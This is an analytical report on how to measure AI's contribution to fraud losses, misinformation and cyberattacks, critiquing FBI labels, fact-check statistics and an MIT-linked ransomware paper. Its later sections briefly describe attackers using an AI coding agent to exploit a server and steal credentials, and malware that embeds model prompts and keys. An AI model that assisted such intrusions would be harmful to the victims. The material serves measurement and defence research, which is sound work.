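SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The figure is probably too low as an estimate of the losses in which criminals used AI. Scammers can use a chatbot to write every message without the victim suspecting it, and the FBI itself points to the gap between $632 million in AI-labelled investment losses and more than $8 billion in investment losses overall. But a true minimum would hold even if some of the labels were wrong, and three things could make the label overstate the losses that AI caused.

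Victims can suspect AI when the scammer didn't use it. A caller who sounded like a grandson may have been a person imitating him over a poor phone line, and a person may have written a polished email without AI. Victims who feel foolish may prefer to believe that the scammer used sophisticated technology.

A scam can also advertise AI without using it. A complaint about a fake "AI trading bot" would qualify for the AI label because it mentions AI, even if a person wrote all the messages and the bot never existed. The FTC has taken action against companies that made false claims about AI's power to earn money. Such scams could account for a large share of AI-labelled losses, because investment fraud makes up 71% of them.

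Some scams that used AI might have succeeded with older methods. The FBI notes that people have manipulated audio and video for decades, and scammers impersonated relatives by phone long before they could clone voices.

An example with invented numbers shows how these errors combine. Suppose 30% of the $893 million involved no AI, leaving $625 million, and victims failed to notice AI in another $2.375 billion of reported losses. AI-enabled losses are then $3 billion, more than three times the FBI's figure. If criminals would have stolen three quarters of that without AI, AI caused $750 million in losses, which is below the FBI's figure, but if they would have stolen only half, AI caused $1.5 billion, which is above it.

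Gallup reported a much higher AI share than the FBI did. It asked 472 people who had lost money to a scam, or lived with someone who had, whether each feature on a list was part of the scam. Twelve percent said the scam included AI or a deepfake, with a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. This is the share of scams in which the household believed AI was involved, and Gallup warned that AI can be hard to detect.

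Gallup's 12% is probably higher than the FBI's 2.2% largely because Gallup asked everyone about AI, while a complaint to the FBI is labeled as AI-related only if AI comes up in it. The two figures would be easier to compare if the FBI also asked every complainant, but victims would still rarely have the evidence to answer. Researchers can run detection software on samples of scam emails, but most victims of phone scams have no recording to test.

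### Other explanations for rising losses

The FBI's figures for five major crime types don't show losses growing fastest in the crimes where the AI label is most common. Losses in those crimes might be expected to grow fastest if AI were driving the increase.

| Crime type | Losses, 2024 | Losses, 2025 | Change | AI-labelled share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $6.57 billion | $8.65 billion | +32% | 7.3% |
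| Business email compromise | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion | +10% | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | $1.46 billion | $2.13 billion | +46% | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $0.67 billion | $0.93 billion | +38% | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $0.41 billion | $0.80 billion | +97% | 0.9% |

Government impersonation fraud almost doubled, but less than 1% of its losses are labeled as AI-related. The FTC also reported a 40% rise in reports of this scam, which it attributed partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls. Those messages are short and nearly identical, so scammers hardly need AI to write them. The AI label is only a rough guide to what caused the increase, because victims may be more likely to notice AI in some crimes than in others, but the low share suggests looking at other causes.

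Cryptocurrency is the most obvious of them. It was involved in $11.4 billion (54%) of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Victims can send it abroad quickly, and banks usually can't reverse the payment. But cryptocurrency explains the level of losses better than the latest increase. Losses involving it rose by 22% in 2025, while all other losses rose by about 31%. Like the AI label, the cryptocurrency label doesn't show that the technology caused the loss, since some victims would have sent the money by bank transfer if cryptocurrency hadn't existed.

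Scam compounds are a second candidate. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. This fraud cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025. Complaints rose by 48% and losses by 25%, so the average loss per complaint fell by about 16%. We would expect this if the compounds were reaching more people, but they could be doing so by using more workers or by using AI to let the same workers hold more conversations. Counts of workers and of messages per worker would help to distinguish the two, but victims' complaints contain neither.

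The evidence on faster payments is weaker. According to Bagdoyan, money sent through a payment app is difficult to get back. In Gallup's survey, 42% of the victims who sent money themselves used a payment app, more than used any other method. These facts show that scammers like fast payments, but not that fast payments caused the recent rise. Britain has had near-instant bank transfers since 2008, and its transfer fraud losses fell between 2021 and 2024.

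The FTC says that reported losses have grown since 2020 largely because more people are reporting losses of $100,000 or more. In the FBI's data for 2025, however, more complaints account for about 70% of the increase in losses. Complaints rose by 17%, from the 859,532 that HSToday gives for 2024, while the average loss rose by 7%. A rise in very large losses also does not explain why victims are losing so much. Scammers may have become more persuasive, with or without AI, or they may be targeting people with more savings.

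Social media could explain part of the rise in reported fraud losses, because it gives scammers a cheap way to find potential victims. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) compares losses in 2025 with those in 2020, a period in which all fraud losses reported to the agency grew a little over fivefold.

Some of the growth may reflect changes in how fraud is reported and counted. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) says that the agency's complaint database gained 70 data sources in 2025, each of which could add reports of frauds that previously went uncounted. In the FBI's data, phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while total phishing complaints fell by more than a third. Criminals are unlikely to have switched targets that completely in two years, so the cause is more likely a change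 in who files these complaints or in how many of them state their age. The shift has little effect on total losses, because phishing complaints involve relatively little money, but phishing accounts for almost half of the 2025 increase in complaints from older people.

These explanations overlap. One victim may meet a scammer on social media, receive messages that a worker in a compound wrote with a chatbot, and lose $200,000 in cryptocurrency. Adding up the losses linked to each factor would count that money several times. The timing of the increase gives some idea of how much AI could have contributed. Losses reported to the FTC grew from about $3 billion in 2020 to nearly $9 billion in 2022, so almost half of the increase up to 2025 came before 2023, ChatGPT's first full year.

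### The $40 billion forecast

In 2024 the Deloitte Center for Financial Services predicted that generative AI could help push US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. The forecast covers all fraud, but companies that sell fraud detection have repeated it many times, often as a forecast of losses from AI fraud. Deloitte based it on complaints to the FBI, and its starting figure is close to the FBI's total of $12.5 billion for all internet crime in 2023. The FBI's complaint data had no AI label then, so Deloitte had no past figures for AI losses to project from.

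So far the forecast looks fairly accurate. Steady growth from $12.3 billion to $40 billion would have brought losses to about $22 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. Only $0.9 billion of that was labeled as AI-related.

This record is little evidence about AI, because the earlier trend predicts almost the same losses. Losses reported to the FBI grew 3.8 times in five years, from about $1.1 billion in 2015 to $4.2 billion in 2020. The same growth from the $10.3 billion reported in 2022 would produce about $39 billion in 2027. If losses do reach $40 billion, that would be just as consistent with AI having had no effect on the total, though people will probably cite the figure as proof that the warnings about AI were right.

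## What should be counted to measure AI-made misinformation?

Analysts can measure fraud by the money victims lose, but misinformation has no natural unit. If someone makes a fake video of a missile strike, 10,000 accounts post it, five million people scroll past it and a few thousand believe it, an analyst could report one false claim, one item, 10,000 posts, five million views or a few thousand changed beliefs. All of these counts are legitimate, but they can follow different trends.

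Counts of false claims, pieces of content and fact-checking articles can differ widely, as they did for the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first week or so, the rating organisation NewsGuard found 18 false war-related claims by Iran, as Lahiri (2026) reported for Euronews. *The AI Propaganda War* (2026), by Cyabra, a company that sells fake-account detection, counted more than 37,000 pieces of AI-generated or manipulated pro-Iranian content in the first week, with over 145 million views. European fact-checkers published 665 articles about the war in March, according to *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network. These figures don't contradict each other, because one false claim can appear in thousands of videos.

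The following example, with invented numbers, shows how AI-made items can multiply while people see no more false content than before.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct false claims | 200 | 200 |
| AI-made items | 500 | **5,000** |
| Other false items | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Views of AI-made items | 5 million | 20 million |
| Views of other false items | 95 million | 80 million |
| All views of false content | 100 million | **100 million** |

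Suppose the number of AI-made false items rises tenfold and their share of all views of false content rises from 5% to 20%. Total views of false content stay flat, because people spend the same amount of time on it and see AI-made items in place of some of the others. Views can also rise when nobody makes any new false items. If a platform changed its recommendations so that each false item reached twice as many people, views would double.

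What to count depends on the claim. To test whether AI has led people to see more false content, analysts need to know how many times the average user views false content, whether or not AI made it, ideally from a random sample of what appeared in people's feeds. Counts of items are more useful for estimating moderators' workload. No public data series tracks views of false content per user, so researchers mostly rely on articles by fact-checkers and notes by social media users.

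### The baseline from before 2024

*AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) provides the longest baseline, drawn from 135,838 English-language fact-checks from 166 websites. Most were published after 2016, and the data ended in November 2023. Over two years, 83 trained raters recorded whether each false claim relied on an image, video or audio, and classified how a large subset of the images misled people.

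About 80% of recent claims relied on media. The most common type of misleading image throughout was the context manipulation, usually a genuine picture with a false caption. Images that displayed a false statement as text came second, and altered or synthetic images were the least common of the three main types. AI-generated images were a tiny part of this last type until the spring of 2023. Within months they became nearly as common as conventional photo edits, but they were still a minority of misleading images overall.

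Part of that growth came from fact-checkers paying more attention to AI images. Dufour and colleagues calculated a "Hype Index", the average number of fact-checks per image. For AI images it spiked in early 2023, around the time a fake picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket went viral, and then fell to about the level of other altered images. Counting articles would have made this spike look like a burst of AI fakes. The researchers avoided this by counting each image only once in their trend, but attention also affects whether an image gets checked at all.

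### What fact-checkers found in 2025 and 2026

EDMO asks its member organisations each month how many fact-checks they published and how many concerned content made or altered with AI. The questionnaire goes to 55 organisations, according to an interview published by the EESC, an EU advisory body. Between 31 and 38 contributed in the months below.

| Month | Fact-checks | Involving AI | Share | Prominent events |
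|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1,502 | 147 | 10% | Israel–Iran war |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% | Bondi Beach attack, farmers' protests |
| January 2026 | 1,633 | 325 | 20% | Crises in Venezuela, Greenland and Iran |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% | US–Israel war on Iran |
| April 2026 | 1,644 | 236 | 14% | Hungarian election |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% | Football World Cup |

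EDMO reported a record share of AI-generated disinformation in June 2025 and another in October, in *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025). It reported further records for December, in *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026), and for January, in *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026). By May 2026 the share had fallen to about 11%, only slightly above the June 2025 record of 10%. In *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026), EDMO suggested that the share dropped in April because there were fewer major crises and because OpenAI had discontinued its video app, Sora.

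The total number of fact-checks can't show a surge in misinformation, because it depends on how many fact-checkers are working. The monthly total ranged only from 1,253 in February 2026 (EDMO, *Monthly brief no. 57*, 2026) to 1,722 the previous October. If false content tripled, the same staff would still publish roughly the same number of articles. A rising share of fact-checks about AI-made content therefore shows that AI fakes are taking up more of fact-checkers' time, but not whether they are replacing other false content or adding to it.

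The share also depends on who is counting. For April 2026, ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) found AI in 291 of 867 fact-checked claims, or 34%, more than twice EDMO's share for the same month. ImageWhisperer uses a different sample, collected from 40 organisations worldwide through a Google service, and labels AI in its own way. Comparing EDMO's 10% for June 2025 with ImageWhisperer's 34% for April 2026 would therefore show the share more than tripling, mostly because the source changed.

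### War with war

The share of fact-checks in EDMO's data that involved AI doubled from 10% in June 2025 to 20% in March 2026, but this could be because more of the fact-checks were about war. Although both months had a war involving Israel and Iran and EDMO used the same method, the war was the subject of 14% of fact-checks in June and 39% in March. If AI had featured in 45% of fact-checks about the war and 4% of all others in both months, the overall share would have risen from 10% to 20% without AI becoming more common in either group. EDMO didn't publish the AI share for war articles alone, so this explanation can't be checked.

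Comparing June 2025 with June 2026 gives a firmer answer, because few fact-checks concerned Iran by June 2026. AI's share of fact-checks on other subjects rose from at most 11% to at least 14%. The 11% is 147 of 1,290, and assumes that AI featured in none of the 212 fact-checks about the war in June 2025. The 14% is 192 of 1,343, and assumes that AI featured in all 18 fact-checks about the conflict with Iran in June 2026.

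The rise may be a poor measure of harm, because a fact-check of an invented football fan counts as much as one of an invented massacre. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributed that month's increase mainly to a craze for AI-generated videos of football fans, many of them sexualised.

Older techniques were still common in both wars. EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025) said that false stories about earlier conflicts had mostly used old footage, and called AI a new tactic in wartime disinformation. EDMO's members encountered AI-made videos most widely that month, but clips from other conflicts and from war games also circulated. AFP's *'Narrative war'* (March 2026) also described recycled images and video-game footage alongside AI-generated combat scenes.

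### Election with election

Concern about AI and elections peaked in 2024, when dozens of countries voted. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 cases from a WIRED magazine project that tracked known uses of AI for political content around the world. Half had no deceptive intent. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making the same content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the other 39 cases, according to Reason. One video thought to be AI-made actually featured a hired actor.

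The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, looked only for AI content that had gone viral. It found 16 cases in the 2024 British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI didn't drive either of the two biggest false stories in the weeks before the US vote, which were about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

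These reviews are reasonable evidence that AI fakes did not flood the 2024 elections, but they don't provide a base rate. WIRED's project could include only the cases that somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many false items made without AI circulated in the same campaigns.

No count of the 2026 elections follows the same rules as either review, so the best available comparison is between individual cases. Before Hungary's election in April 2026, fact-checkers found deepfakes of the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, and an AI-generated picture of a huge crowd supporting the prime minister, Viktor Orbán. They also traced large payments to promote AI videos on Facebook that attacked Magyar's party. AI use in this election seems more systematic than in most of the 2024 cases, though Hungarian fact-checkers were also looking harder. Across all EDMO's members, the AI share was lower in the month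 of the vote than in the month before.

Orbán lost the Hungarian election heavily. In *Orbán's Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation is Not a Political Magic Trick* (2026), the Hungarian fact-checkers Fülöp and Teczár warned readers not to infer the effect of falsehoods from an election result, whichever side wins. Without the AI videos, Orbán might have lost by more or by less.

### AI fakes, edits and old footage

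*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of the three techniques. It covers about 152,000 posts on the social network X with allegedly misleading images or videos. The researchers collected the posts from Community Notes, a system in which X users write corrections and rate one another's, using notes written between January 2021 and January 2026. They sorted the posts using keywords and an AI model.

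| | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine but miscaptioned | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% |

Over the whole period, miscaptioned posts outnumbered AI-generated ones by almost five to one. In a typical case quoted in *MMMMM* (2026), a photograph of a 2023 Houthi military parade circulated in 2025 as if it were new. But that period includes years when few people could make AI videos. AI-generated content grew steadily and accelerated towards the end, with surges after the release of new image and video generators. The volume of edited content stayed fairly stable, which is some evidence that AI added to older kinds of fakery instead of replacing them.

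Views of AI-made misinformation may have grown faster than the number of posts. Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if it was in the top 1% that month for likes, reposts and replies. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among all posts in the dataset, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common. But users can only write notes about posts they have seen and doubted. If obscure AI fakes go unnoticed more often than obscure miscaptioned photos, the AI posts in the dataset will look unusually viral.

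Most of these posts are also still only accusations. A note appears publicly only after users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Among posts with allegedly AI-generated videos, about 36% had a note on which raters reached any consensus, compared with about 30% for the other types. Users can also be wrong. In 2024, according to Verdict, people shared genuine 2015 footage of the British MP Rachael Maskell as if it were recent, and it looked AI-generated because the words and lip movements didn't match.

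### Breaks in the series

Several changes since 2023 make these trends harder to interpret.

**Fact-checking has lost funding.** In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme, which had paid organisations to check posts on Facebook and Instagram. PolitiFact, Check Your Fact and Lead Stories, three of the five largest sources in the AMMeBa dataset, had taken part. Anyone extending the dataset past 2025 would have to check whether these organisations now publish less or choose different subjects. With fewer fact-checkers, the recorded count of AI fakes could fall even if the actual number rose.

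**Researchers have lost access to platform data.** X ended free access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, in 2024. These changes mainly affect measures of views. Chrysidis and colleagues retrieved posts with a third-party software library and had to leave out any that had been deleted or whose authors X had suspended. Posts from 2023 have had longer to disappear than posts from 2025. If AI fakes are more likely than old photos to be removed, the dataset understates early AI use and exaggerates the rise.

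Bots now write some of the Community Notes on X, which opened the programme to automated note writers in mid-2025. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) dates the software interface to June, and *Needs More Ratings* (2026) dates the authorisation to July. The number of notes can therefore grow even if the number of misleading posts does not, and the share of notes about AI-made content can change if bots are better at spotting some kinds of fakes than others. New AI video generators arrived later the same year, so their effect on the notes is hard to separate from the effect of the bots.

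**The rules for creators have changed.** In March 2026, X began suspending accounts from its revenue-sharing scheme if they posted AI-generated war footage without saying so, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). Some creators may have stopped making such videos, but others may have started labelling them. A labelled video might drop out of a count of deceptive content even if just as many people watch it.

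**Fakes are harder to recognise.** If fact-checkers identify a smaller share of AI fakes each year, their count can hide growth in the number of fakes, just as a fall in reporting can hide a rise in fraud. Fakes in the audio add to the problem. In the British videos examined in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), AI was suspected in the picture alone in 26 cases and in the audio in 21, so anyone who checked only the picture would have missed those 21.

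Counts can also err in the other direction, by including false claims that real footage is AI-made. In March 2026, people shared genuine footage of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as an AI fake to support a rumour that he was dead. Nobody needed AI to make that claim. Fact-checkers have to record such cases separately, or an increase in people dismissing real videos will look like an increase in fake ones.

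### Does cheaper production matter?

Even a perfect count of AI-made items would not settle whether AI has made misinformation worse. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, argued that such fears were overblown. They addressed three of them:

- AI will increase the quantity of misinformation. But false content was already plentiful, and most people see little of it, because a small minority who want it do most of the consuming.
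- AI will improve its quality. But crude fakes already work on people inclined to believe them, and a polished one can look less authentic.
- AI will personalise it. But, as the Oxford Internet Institute summarises the argument, generative AI hardly changes the systems used to target messages, and most recipients pay little attention anyway.

On this view, demand and distribution limit misinformation, so cheaper production should change little. The 2024 cases fit this view. PolitiFact reported that the fake robocall imitating President Biden's voice cost $1 and took 20 minutes to make. A voice actor might have charged a few hundred dollars, which a political campaign could easily afford. In Hungary, the AI videos needed an advertising budget to reach people, according to an investigation summarised by EDMO.

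The cost argument is weaker for large volumes. At $300 each, the 39 deceptive items in Kapoor and Narayanan's review would have cost less than $12,000 to make by hand, and the 37,000 items in Cyabra's report about $11 million. Propagandists could have used old footage for many of these, but probably not all, particularly if they wanted scenes of events that never happened.

Automation may also make misinformation easier to distribute. Cyabra attributed the pro-Iranian campaign to tens of thousands of fake accounts, and Euronews reported that AI bots flooded comment sections before Moldova's 2025 election. Such accounts can make a view seem popular and push posts into recommendations. Cyabra reported 145 million views for the campaign, but that averages only about 3,900 per item. The total also doesn't show how many viewers were real people, how many believed what they saw, or how many would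 otherwise have watched a recycled clip of another war.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes part of both positions. It found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks, and that social context strongly affects whether content spreads. An openly artificial video that mocks a politician can be effective propaganda without deceiving anyone, so a count of deceptive deepfakes would leave it out.

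The other reply to Simon and colleagues comes from experiments on persuasion. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, that used a misleading article written by AI. The article influenced participants' reasoning whether they were told that a person or an AI had written it. Warning them about AI beforehand lowered their trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence, while correcting the article afterwards did reduce it. In larger experiments, published by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* in 2025, almost 77,000 British participants discussed political issues with chatbots. The conversations changed opinions more than a written message from the same kind of system did. That result weakens the argument about inattention, since people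 who choose to talk to a chatbot are already paying attention to it.

Persuasive power is still not an incidence rate. The number of people misled is roughly:

**people misled = people who see the content × share who pay attention × share of those whose beliefs change**

An experiment measures only the last factor, because researchers recruit the participants and show them the content. Suppose a false article changes the beliefs of 5% of attentive readers. If a million people see it and one in ten reads it properly, it misleads 5,000 people. If only 20,000 people see it, it misleads 100. The experiment would give the same result in both cases, so it can't show whether misinformation is rising. Even if AI wrote the article, not all 5,000 cases would be due to AI, since some of those readers would otherwise have believed a false article written by a person.

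## How can analysts tell whether AI was involved and whether it mattered?

Evidence that somebody used AI ranges from an AI company's own logs to a victim's suspicion. Even the best evidence of use doesn't show whether AI made a difference, so analysts have to estimate that separately.

### Grades of evidence that somebody used AI

| Grade | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI provider's logs of what an attacker asked for and received | Misses attackers who use other providers or run a model themselves |
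| 2 | Prompts or model calls recovered from malware | Misses malware that AI wrote but that never contacts a model |
| 3 | A text detector with measured error rates | Gives a share for a large set of messages, but can be wrong about any one of them |
| 4 | An investigator's inference from the style of some code or a gang's reputation | Has an unknown error rate |
| 5 | A victim's belief | Misses AI that nobody noticed, and includes people mistaken for AI |

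An AI provider's logs can show exactly what the AI did. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, describe an espionage campaign that their employer, Anthropic, disrupted in November 2025. The attackers had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exploit a flaw in a public web server, collect login credentials and use them to move through the victim's cloud systems. A person directed the final download of stolen data. The victim would have struggled to tell from its own network records how the work was split between the AI and the person. But the provider chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders usually can't inspect the logs.

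Some malware sends prompts to an AI model while it runs, and it needs an access key to use a commercial model. *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, explains that researchers can search files for these keys and prompts. SentinelLABS searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. Its *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* reports that more than 7,000 files contained keys. Most were not malicious, and their developers had leaked the keys, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. Counting every file with a key as AI malware would therefore have produced thousands of false positives. The team found actual malware only by also looking for prompts and judging whether their purpose was malicious.

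Even a genuine malicious prompt doesn't prove that a crime occurred. The security company ESET thought it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware in criminal use and named it PromptLock. The program did use AI to write its code, but it was a prototype by university researchers, as Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* recounts. PromptLock ran its model locally, so no AI company would have had a log of an attack that used it.

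Investigators' inferences are harder to assess. An analyst who suspects AI because a script has unusually tidy comments may be right, but few analysts have tested their judgement on scripts of known origin. Victims' beliefs are even weaker evidence, and the FBI's keyword label depends largely on them.

### The paper that found AI in 80.83% of ransomware attacks

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 80.83% of the ransomware attacks recorded in 2024 to "threat actors utilizing AI". Two of its four authors worked at Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research programme at MIT's business school, and the other two at Safe Security, which sells software for assessing cyber risk.

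The paper's tables show how they arrived at the figure.

1. They classed eight ransomware gangs as AI-enabled.
2. They counted every attack by those gangs in 2024 as linked to AI, which gave 2,272 attacks. Two gangs, LockBit and RansomHub, accounted for 60% of them.
3. They divided by 2,811, which they described as the total number of recorded ransomware events.

But 2,811 is the number of attacks in 2024 by only ten gangs, the eight plus Play and Medusa. The 80.83% is therefore the eight gangs' share of attacks by those ten, not of all ransomware attacks. Two of the ransomware trackers discussed earlier imply roughly 4,800 to 5,700 named victims in 2024. If the paper counted similar events, the eight gangs committed between 40% and 47% of the total, even if every label was correct.

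The same table shows that in 2023 the eight gangs committed 2,262 of the ten gangs' 2,751 attacks, or 82%. Their share therefore fell slightly in 2024, although the paper describes a surge in AI-driven ransomware. The method cannot detect a surge in AI use because, like CrowdStrike's count, it labels attackers instead of attacks. A gang's attacks count as AI attacks even if they happened before the gang first used AI.

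The evidence for the labels is also thin. For four gangs, responsible for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, the paper cites CISA advisories. *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) reports that none of these advisories mentions AI. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page whose title warned that the gang was "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period the paper covers. Only one of the eight sources, an article about Funksec (74 attacks), has a title that describes a gang as already using AI. The paper also cites a Microsoft blog post and a public list of attackers who use AI, so some labels may have better support, but it never defines what makes a gang AI-enabled.

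The security researcher Marcus Hutchins concluded that the working definition covered any gang known to use AI for anything. He had tracked many of the gangs in his job and wrote that they did not use AI. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, said he had never seen a case of AI ransomware. Both know the field well, but their statements are investigators' inferences too, because a gang could have a chatbot polish its emails without leaving any trace in the victim's systems.

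Critics also objected that the paper describes defunct malware as AI-powered. Beaumont, for example, pointed to Emotet, which had not existed for years, and to the claim that the REvil gang used AI to set its ransom demands. Neither Emotet nor REvil is among the ten gangs used to calculate the 80.83%, so these objections damage the paper's credibility but don't affect that figure, and they are less serious than the problems with its labels and denominator.

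Safe Security had a commercial interest in the result. Gooding noted that the company markets an AI-driven risk platform, and that the paper urges organisations to adopt AI for managing cyber risk and cites the company's own marketing. Companies also pay to take part in the MIT programme. Techzine reported that two MIT professors sit on the board of Safe Security, which funds the collaboration. This conflict of interest is a good reason to check the calculation behind the number, though it doesn't make the number wrong.

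For about six months, few people seem to have checked. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that more than 2,272 attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence", a much stronger claim than that gangs known to use AI had carried them out. MIT took the paper offline by 31 October, after the critics publicised their objections. Church's article for MIT Sloan, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, now has an editor's note saying that it no longer refers to the paper. Siegel promised a revised version. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, he said the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware attacks is increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it". The first point may be true, but his paper can't support it without that measurement.

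### Calibrating detectors on older emails

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) had a similar aim but a much better method. The researchers were from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda. They couldn't know whether a person or an AI had written a given email in 2025, but they could be almost certain that people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT came out.

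Researchers ran three AI-text detectors on hundreds of thousands of malicious and unwanted emails that Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. Any email from before November 2022 that a detector flagged was almost certainly a false positive, so the researchers used emails from that period to estimate each detector's false-positive rate. They also generated emails with several language models to measure each detector's sensitivity, the share of AI text it caught.

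All three detectors showed a steady rise in AI-written emails after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise detector, the researchers estimated that by April 2025 AI had written at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages. The difference is plausible because spammers need large volumes of text, while a criminal trying to get one finance director to transfer money can spend time on the message.

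Barracuda also had a commercial interest, since it sells protection against such emails. But its researchers and their academic partners measured their error rate and described their method, so other researchers can repeat the test on their own emails. That was not possible with the ransomware labelling, which had no stated rule.

The estimate covers only emails that Barracuda caught, although the title of Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) refers to spam in people's inboxes. If AI-written emails are better at evading filters, they make up a larger share of the spam that reaches inboxes than of the spam Barracuda caught.

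The calibration also becomes less reliable over time. People may now write more like chatbots, or use software that corrects their grammar, which would raise the false-positive rate above its 2022 level. Language models are also getting better at imitating human writing. Sublime Security's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting* cites a 2024 mathematical result that the best possible detector gets worse as AI text becomes more like human text.

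The researchers also found that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer errors than the human-written ones. Some were reworded versions of the same message, perhaps because attackers were testing which wording got past filters. But the AI-written emails were no more urgent, and urgency is a standard way of pressuring victims. Hao told Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails and had not changed their strategies. The study therefore shows that AI use is widespread, but not that it has led to more victims or more emails. Counts of phishing sites were lower in 2025 than in 2023.

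### Correcting a detector's count

A detector flags some human-written emails and misses some AI-written ones, so the share it flags is not the share that AI wrote. The flagged share has two parts:

**flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate**

Rearranging gives the correction:

**true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)**

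Suppose a detector flags 8% of emails as AI-written, with a false-positive rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 80% (all invented numbers). The true share of AI-written emails is (8 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5) = 4%, half the flagged share. In a batch of 1,000 emails, AI wrote 40, and the detector flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 960 that people wrote, so 60% of the 80 flagged emails are mistakes. The corrected figure is a good estimate for the batch, but a flag would be a poor basis for accusing the sender of any one email of using AI.

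The correction is much less reliable when AI use is rare. The table shows the estimated true share for two flagged shares if the false-positive rate is slightly below or above 5%.

| Flagged share | False-positive rate 3% | 5% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6.5% | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 56% | 68.8% | 68.0% | 67.1% |

An error of two percentage points can cut the estimated share of AI-written emails by almost two thirds when that share is small, but it hardly matters when AI writes most of the emails. The earliest part of any adoption curve is therefore the least certain, and analysts need that part to date the start of an AI effect.

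Changes in a detector's accuracy can also create false trends. Suppose, in the first example, that AI still writes 4% of emails a year later, but people's writing has changed and the false-positive rate is now 8%. The detector flags 10.9% of emails, and an analyst who still assumes a 5% false-positive rate will conclude that AI's share has almost doubled to 7.8%. Falling sensitivity can create a false decline. If AI writes 40% of emails in both years but sensitivity drops from 80% to 50%, an analyst who still assumes 80% will estimate that AI's share has fallen to 24%. Avoiding these errors requires recalibrating the detector with recent text of known authorship, but recent text that certainly came from people is increasingly hard to find.

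### What 832 banned accounts show

Guru and colleagues also analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account out of 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help and through which interface, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second.

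This is very strong evidence that people used AI for hacking. For instance, 560 accounts used Claude to develop malware, and 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. But the trend describes banned accounts, and Anthropic could ban only those it detected. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

An example with invented numbers shows how large that contribution could be. The same attackers are on the platform in both halves of the year, and the only change is that the company gets better at finding the higher-risk ones.

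| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk attackers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Higher-risk attackers | 500 | 500 |
| Share of lower-risk attackers detected | 20% | 20% |
| Share of higher-risk attackers detected | 20% | **50%** |
| Banned accounts | 300 | 450 |
| Higher-risk share of banned accounts | 33% | **56%** |

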